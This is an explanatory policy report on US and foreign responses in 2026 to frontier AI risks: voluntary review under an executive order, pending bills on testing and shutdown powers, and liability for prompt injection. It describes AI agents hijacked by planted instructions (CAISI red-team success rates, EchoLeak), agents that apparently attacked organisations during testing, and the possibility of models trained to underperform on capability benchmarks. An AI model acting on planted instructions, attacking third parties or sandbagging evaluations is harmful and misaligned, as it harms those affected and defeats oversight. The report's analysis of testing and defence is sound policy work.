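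The incidents also complicated the case for testing models before release, which Anthropic and Senator Warner had both wanted in June to make mandatory. At Hugging Face and in Anthropic's exercises, the testing itself put outsiders at risk. By the time the bills and the White House accord followed, the argument had widened to how developers run models before customers use them.

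## What does Washington require of developers?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires companies to have AI models tested or approved before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review. Congress is considering several bills that would require outside testing but has passed none. The binding rules are mostly older ones, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Fable 5, along with a few state laws.

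| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Binding once Commerce applies them to a company | Access by foreign persons |
| State laws on frontier models | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| June 2 order and August framework | Voluntary | Government access to models with advanced hacking abilities |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |
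| Bills in Congress | Proposed | Outside testing, and powers to block or shut down a model |

### The June 2 order

Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). IBM reported that an earlier draft asked for government access 90 days before release. The final text asks for up to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

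Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
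3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to hospitals and software maintainers on October 1 and to everyone else on December 1, the government could have it from September 1, three months before the public.

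This timing also means a review can delay defenders. If a model is otherwise ready, a 30-day review could use up a seventh to a quarter of its lead over Chinese open-weight models, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months. The 90 days in the earlier draft could have used up about two-fifths to three-quarters. Industry's complaint about delay therefore had some merit on security as well as commercial grounds.

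The benchmark measures hacking ability, and the order does not mention testing safeguards, though the agencies may do so anyway. A test of the underlying model would rate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 equally, although the June dispute was about the safeguards that distinguish them.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so Commerce did not break the order when it restricted Fable 5 ten days later. Developers who had taken the order as a promise of no licensing still had reason to feel misled, since the export controls required licences for two models.

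The rest of the order is mainly about defence. Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Other agencies were to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

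OpenAI and IBM welcomed the order. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates mechanisms including the NSA's benchmark and a government-run review window. Another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the order gives officials a role in deciding who gets early access but sets no criteria for choosing partners.

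*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risk. The report also notes that the order relies on existing funds and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

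### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The administration has not published the August framework. The framework exempts open-weight models, so it does not cover the models that attackers can run without any safeguards.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the benchmark's tasks became public, they could end up in training data, which would make scores a less accurate measure of a model's abilities. A developer that wanted to avoid the covered label could also train its model to do badly on the tasks. Foreign intelligence services might learn from a published threshold how much hacking ability worries US agencies. Participating companies also give the government confidential details of unreleased models, which the order requires it to protect.

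These reasons apply more to the tests and the companies' secrets than to the procedure. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The administration could publish how long reviews last, whether testers attack the safeguards and what happens when officials object to a release, without revealing the tests. Without this information, a company outside the talks has trouble planning for a review, and nobody outside can check whether two companies were treated the same. Anthropic complained in June that Commerce gave it no specific details of the government's concern, and an unpublished procedure does little to prevent that from happening again.

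NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI similarly did not provide for public transparency or cover every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service. Keeping the framework secret does not remove the risk, also raised by the service, that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### The accord and the auditors

In mid-September, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the idea on September 14. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that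 the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face bad publicity but no fine. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head the force. The deadline appears to rest on the accord, not a statute, and there is no public sign of a penalty for missing it.

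The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors check. Confirming that a company followed its own safety plan does not show that the plan is good or that the safeguards would survive a week of attacks by experts. A company could pass such an audit and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak. The deadline also leaves each company only a few weeks to find auditors who understand these systems and have no financial ties to the company.

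### Do releases need approval in practice?

Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, developers already need approval in practice to release a model, regardless of section 3(c).

The public record shows that officials have influenced who gets the most capable models. The White House objected when Anthropic first tried to widen access to Mythos, and in June the Commerce Department kept the right to change the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. Developers also know that Commerce can force a model offline within hours, so a sensible company would probably want to hear from officials before a major launch, even though the law does not require it.

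No published rule requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and no developer appears to have reported that the government blocked a release in advance. Anthropic reportedly heard no objection before it launched Fable 5, yet officials demanded its withdrawal three days later. A licence would at least have given Anthropic a decision to rely on and the public a standard for judging that decision. The current informal arrangement provides neither, though it gives officials considerable influence.

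### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June and then split into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size:

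- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor and register with Commerce.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that Commerce licenses.

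The yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its safety plan. The assessor would judge whether the plan and the company's protections were good enough, and report to Commerce at least every six months. It would therefore examine safeguards as well as capabilities, but the bill does not require it to test the safeguards by attacking them. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which Commerce would have to find adequate.

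The test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from weapons, an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Competent assessors could easily weigh a new model's benefits differently, so much would depend on the regulations that the Commerce Department wrote.

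An assessment would not be a release gate, and a company could release a model between two reports. The power to stop a model would belong to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
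2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The order must describe the problem and state the conditions for lifting the order.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
4. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.
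5. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, DC.

In the Fable 5 dispute, this would have required Lutnick to explain why the bypass threatened deaths or damage on that scale and what Anthropic had to do about it. He could have made a plausible case if the bypass gave everyone the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but he would have struggled if it produced only what Anthropic described.

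Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would not have fitted the bill well. The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", and Kimi K2.7 is a foundation model. Anthropic could still have cited the definition's weapons clause, which covers only help that is "not publicly available". A court might then have had to decide whether a model that can be downloaded from a Chinese laboratory is publicly available.

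However, the bill would have barred courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have begun and ended before any judge considered the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but a future Secretary could use export controls again by claiming that misuse by foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter cited, is a different concern.

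### How the other bills compare

In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with people doing little of the work. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, then published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three.

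| Bill | Who assesses models | Who can block one | On what grounds | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Private assessors that the developer hires and Commerce licenses | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Federal government | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
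| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, alongside government safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in Commerce | Release requires approval | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR would require developers to wait for the government's permission before releasing a model. Currently, they can release one unless the government finds a reason to stop it. The change would only partly protect against another sudden shutdown like June's, because outsiders can find a new bypass even after government testing, as Amazon's researchers did.

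Developers pay private assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. FRONTIER would require conflict-of-interest rules and let Commerce revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, said in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would keep pace with the technology better than fixed rules. The July text weakens that accountability by protecting licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

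Government testers would avoid the conflict over fees but need money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for a release gate, notes that the gate's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That seems right while the number of developers stays small. But government assessment would still leave a company exposed to political pressure, and in June the NSA and CAISI reportedly took very different views of the same safeguards.

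SAFE's evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. This matters because agents attacked real organisations during testing over the summer. FRONTIER's July text covers internal use too, but through reports and assessments that could come months later. The June order does not cover internal testing. SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could have a clearer legal claim.

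The SAFE draft's most ambitious provision concerns the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources they put into development, within set limits, and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Safeguards against malicious code are a small part of the draft, and opposition to the pacing provision might defeat the testing rules too.

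The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models. The agency has the expertise and would already run the classified benchmark, but it also gathers intelligence and may want to use the same hacking abilities itself. Its findings would probably be harder for the public to check than CAISI's.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a working way to suspend them or shut them down. Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face breach and complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. But Anthropic already had a way to stop both models, since it took them offline within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. A kill switch would be more useful during an incident like the one at Hugging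 Face, if staff noticed the problem and chose to use it, but it would not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

The office also cites AI Policy Institute polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people would object to an off switch in principle, so the figure is weak evidence that voters would accept the costs of licensing or testing.

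Anthropic's draft would let only a judge halt a model. This would have protected the company in June, when it had 90 minutes to comply with a demand it considered baseless. The delay while a judge heard evidence could be dangerous if criminals were already using a jailbreak against a power grid. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, but a judge with no technical staff might defer to the government or to the developer. FRONTIER gives more weight to speed. Adding to it a court review of provisional orders within a few days would be a reasonable compromise.

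Mandatory review was proposed before Mythos. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of the Senate bills then under discussion to advance soon.

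### Who wants mandatory review, and who resists it

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a company can leave a voluntary one as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Amodei and Senator Warner both called for mandatory testing in June. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and a government power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

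Trump questions why companies would ask for regulation. He wrote in September that strong rules would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". One answer is that a careful company loses customers to a careless one unless the same rules bind both. Another is that the largest developers can afford compliance costs that would hurt a new rival. FRONTIER reduces that advantage by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with billions in revenue. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that this would let smaller firms build products without unnecessary federal red tape.

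In the June 2 order, the administration says it refuses to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that inconsistent rules could lead smaller businesses to withdraw services from some states. CCIA estimates that replacing state AI rules with a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. CCIA's argument is also more about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should test models.

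Some supporters of testing are also cautious because the June suspension showed how quickly officials could act on evidence that the public could not see. Anyone who thinks Commerce treated Anthropic unfairly has reason to fear giving the department licensing power. Those who think the bypass was serious can answer that the lack of a proper procedure caused much of the trouble. Both groups could accept a law that requires written reasons, sets a clear threshold and gives developers a fast appeal.

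Disclosure and outside audits have the most agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates already support them. There is more disagreement over who may stop a release and whether Washington should override the states.

### State law

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the House's June draft borrowed much of their approach but defined some terms differently. For three years, the draft would have blocked state rules on how developers build models, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that it could override all three states' laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed but thought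 this provision made it harmful overall. Safety groups quoted by ArcaMax made similar objections. Without a statute, the administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement saying that some of them conflict with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replies that only Congress can override state law. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican lawmaker's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

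### What the new Democratic majorities change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259-173 in the House and 56-44 in the Senate, and will control committees, hearings and the House schedule from January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take work from their own committees.

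The majorities have already affected the bills. The technology industry had hoped for a federal law that overrode state rules, but none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state rules. FRONTIER lost some Republican support over the change, at least for now. Obernolte, who co-wrote the first version, has not signed on to Trahan's revision. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

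Even with a majority, Democrats would need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which would mean about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. Trump also has less reason to sign the new versions, because the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and these bills would leave stricter state laws in place.

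Some Republicans support these proposals. Maloy helped write the SAFE draft, and Moran co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. Moran also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write legislation and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

All the pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators might not begin routine testing until September 2028. By comparison, an open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos Preview in 2026.

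## Who is responsible for preventing prompt injection?

Official guidance divides the work of preventing prompt injection between the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that run them. Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, and no court appears to have decided who must pay when a planted instruction causes a loss.

The US forced Fable 5 offline over one reported jailbreak, but no government appears to have withdrawn a model because attackers could hijack agents running on it through prompt injection. One likely reason is that a jailbroken model can help a criminal attack anyone, while a hijacked agent can use only the access its owner gave it, so officials can ask the owner to limit that access. This reasoning is weaker for coding agents, because a flaw planted by a hijacked agent can reach people who use the finished software but never chose the agent.

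The contrast also has exceptions. US testers compare models on how easily attackers can hijack them, and the EU's AI Act will legally require some systems to resist manipulated inputs.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute is now CAISI, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes, and the tests are online as CAISI's *Technical Blog*. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK's AISI to design attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on tasks the testers had set aside. They developed the attacks in a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking software.

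The testers also tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, and the repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI warned that rare success at the file theft could matter more than frequent success at the email. The model dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. An organisation deciding what an agent may do still needs figures for each kind of harm.

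More recently, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases the testers got them to send phishing emails, run malware and leak login details. CAISI also helped analyse the Gray Swan competition and reported that attacks developed against the most robust models were more likely to work on weaker ones than the reverse.

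CAISI offered these comparisons as information for people choosing a model and did not propose blocking any model because of them. The comparisons could still affect sales, and members of Congress who want to keep Chinese models out of government systems could cite the DeepSeek results.

### NIST's work on voluntary standards

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its request in the Federal Register (2026) covered both attacks on agents and harm that models cause without an attacker. NIST (2026) planned to use the answers to write voluntary guidelines. The request was part of a wider effort on agent standards, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects to influence government purchasing and bank supervision.

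CAISI staff summarised the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage companies from using them. They also thought that ordinary security practices still applied but needed adapting.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a separate review for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, covers more than 80 of the filings. It reports that indirect prompt injection was the threat respondents most agreed on. Several respondents, including Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, wanted at least one control that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so model developers themselves accept that customers should not rely on the model alone.

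Anthropic and Microsoft also told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant emailed patient records to a stranger, nobody would have broken into the hospital's network in the usual sense, and staff might not know which reporting procedure to follow.

Trade associations asked NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary status may make little practical difference, because a published NIST standard would probably become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. Insurers and government buyers could also start to require it.

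### Advice to organisations that run agents

On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the underlying model, but much of its advice is for the companies that sell agents and the organisations that run them.

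The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Each organisation should also set out in its policies who is legally accountable for the system.

Taken literally, the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would rule out much of what companies already do with them. For example, a coding agent that can change a shop's login page is not doing a low-risk task. The guidance isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to expect stricter compliance standards and to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

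In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told owners of AI systems to manage prompt injection as a lasting risk and to beware of any seller who claims to "stop" it.

The European standards body ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles and indicates who is primarily responsible for each. AI News lists the three main roles as developers, system operators and data custodians, and explains that a financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and an operator. The company that trained a model and the company that adapted it can therefore both be developers, which leaves it unclear how responsibility is divided between them.

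The UK's voluntary code of practice uses similar labels. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) explains that developers and operators share responsibility for designing systems to withstand attacks, while developers alone keep the audit trail. In January, Wired-Gov reported that the government would update the code to match ETSI's standard.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

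Article 15 goes further than this guidance because it is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must cover inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article does not name prompt injection, but it appears to cover a hidden instruction that changes a system's output.

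Whether the duty applies depends on the system's purpose. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the CV-scoring system in David C's example would have to comply. An ordinary email assistant or coding agent usually would not, although an attacker who hijacked one might do more damage.

The duty falls on the system's provider, which is normally the company that sells it under its own name. A recruiter who only uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system's operation. The supplier of the underlying model is not responsible under Article 15 unless it is also the system's provider, though the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models.

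A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Who pays when a planted instruction causes a loss?

Suppose a coding agent follows an instruction hidden in a downloaded file and weakens the login check on a shop's website. Thieves then use the flaw to steal customers' data. The thieves are liable, but the police may never find them, so the customers would probably seek compensation from the companies involved.

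Ordinary law offers some ways to do this. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, set out the main options at an October discussion. To claim negligence, the customers would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury. Product liability could apply if the agent counts as a product and was defective or had inadequate warnings. The Commission could also act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, which might include advertising an agent as immune to prompt injection.

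The table shows how the arguments might go in the shop's case.

| Company | Argument against it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which ran the agent | It published the agent's code without a proper review | The change looked like an ordinary edit, and the shop followed official guidance |
| The company that built the agent | The default settings gave the agent too much freedom | It warned customers about outside files, and the shop installed one |
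| The company that developed the model | The model was much easier to hijack than its rivals | No known model resists every attack, and the developer did not control the agent's access |

Causation could be the hardest part to prove. In the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents work together, it can be difficult to tell which component or design choice led to a mistake. The logs may also look normal, because a trusted agent carried out the attacker's instructions. An organisation that kept poor records might struggle to defend itself or pass the blame to its supplier.

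Contracts can also shift the cost. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term could stop the shop from recovering its losses from the provider, but it would generally not stop the shop's own customers from suing, since they never agreed to it.

Courts have had little chance to test any of this. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* described several actions against OpenAI this autumn, including a California nonprofit's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach and a request by Florida's attorney general for limits on the company's development of new models. Because these actions concern agents that attacked on their own, they will not settle how to divide blame when a third party planted the instruction, though they may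 clarify what precautions a developer owes outsiders.

In June, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). A company whose assistant repeated a planted falsehood might face similar reasoning, but the parallel is loose because the case did not involve an attacker or stolen data.

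Congress may add a new basis for legal claims. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. The law firm Dickinson Wright says the bill could make both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when agents hack something. An assistant that leaks files it had permission to open may not count as hacking, so the bill might help victims of the Hugging Face breach more than victims of a planted instruction.

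### A flaw in Microsoft's assistant

One of the best-documented cases of prompt injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The assistant can read a company's emails and documents, and an outsider could have used a planted instruction to extract some of that data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

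No court appears to have held anyone liable. Without a known loss, a customer would have had little basis for a negligence claim. Microsoft repaired the flaw even though Copilot relied on OpenAI's models. Customers did not need to install anything and could not have fixed the flaw themselves, but they could have reduced the possible damage beforehand by limiting which documents Copilot could read.

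### Developers or deployers?

One argument for giving developers more of the responsibility is that only they can retrain a model, and one improvement protects every customer. Models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks, as the Gray Swan competition showed. A small clinic cannot run a test with hundreds of attackers, so it depends on what the developer discloses. Terms that make the clinic responsible for every mistake also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the model.

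One argument for placing more of the duty on deployers, the organisations that use agents in their work, is that no developer can make a model immune. Developers also often do not know whether a customer has connected the model to a public website or to the payroll. The industry group CCIA (2026) compares a model to "a brain without a body" and an agent to the worker that uses it, and warns against applying rules written for one use of AI to another. CCIA's members include companies that develop models, so it has an interest in separating models from agents, but the same model is clearly more dangerous with access to a bank account than without it.

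Deployers do not fully control access either. The company that builds the agent decides which permissions it requests and which protections are on by default, and deployers cannot refuse permissions the agent needs to work, such as an email assistant's access to email. The builder's choices can matter more than the model, as Anthropic's browser tests of auto mode suggested. Anthropic developed the model and built that safeguard, and OpenAI does both for its own agents, so a stricter duty on product builders would often apply to the largest model developers anyway.

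Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reasonable precaution. If every model can fail, one successful attack is weak evidence that the developer was careless. Hiding poor test results or promising complete protection would be much stronger evidence. A deployer would be hard to defend if it let an agent that reads strangers' emails make payments without approval, because official guidance has warned against this since at least December 2025. Small organisations without security staff may never read that guidance, which is a good reason to make the product builder responsible for safe default settings.

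## How have other governments responded?

Other governments have mostly responded to the June suspension by negotiating for access to American models. Some also want legal powers over the companies that make them. The European Union had already given itself such powers, which took effect in August 2026. The UK runs a respected testing institute that cannot block a release. China checks AI services before the public can use them, though mainly for forbidden content.

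Besides affecting users of Fable 5, the order cut off about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries from Mythos 5 overnight. Anthropic had given them the model to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, the countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea.

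### The G7 summit at Évian

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7 countries met in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who also attended, shared the concern and said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure.

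Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner. It would have let approved countries or private companies use the most advanced American models for cyber defence despite the restrictions. The White House said it was staying in contact with its allies, but the summit ended without a deal, and Clubic reports that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

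The heads of the leading AI companies joined a working lunch on the last day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada was in favour. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

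None of this produced a binding commitment. The coalition would also have been led by the government that had just cut off all the other members, so they would have needed some assurance that it would not happen again. The companies had a commercial interest in such an assurance because they were losing foreign customers.

### Who got access afterwards

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick approved a list of "trusted partners" for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list consisted of more than 100 US institutions, and described frustration among European officials at depending on decisions in Washington. No G7 version of the scheme appears to have come into force. Commerce dropped the remaining licence requirement on June 30 but kept the power to restrict access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)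 noted.

Foreign organisations have since had to arrange access one at a time, which can be slow. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, in late May, but the two sides disagreed about its type and scope, and the June order complicated the talks further. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 but did not get Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

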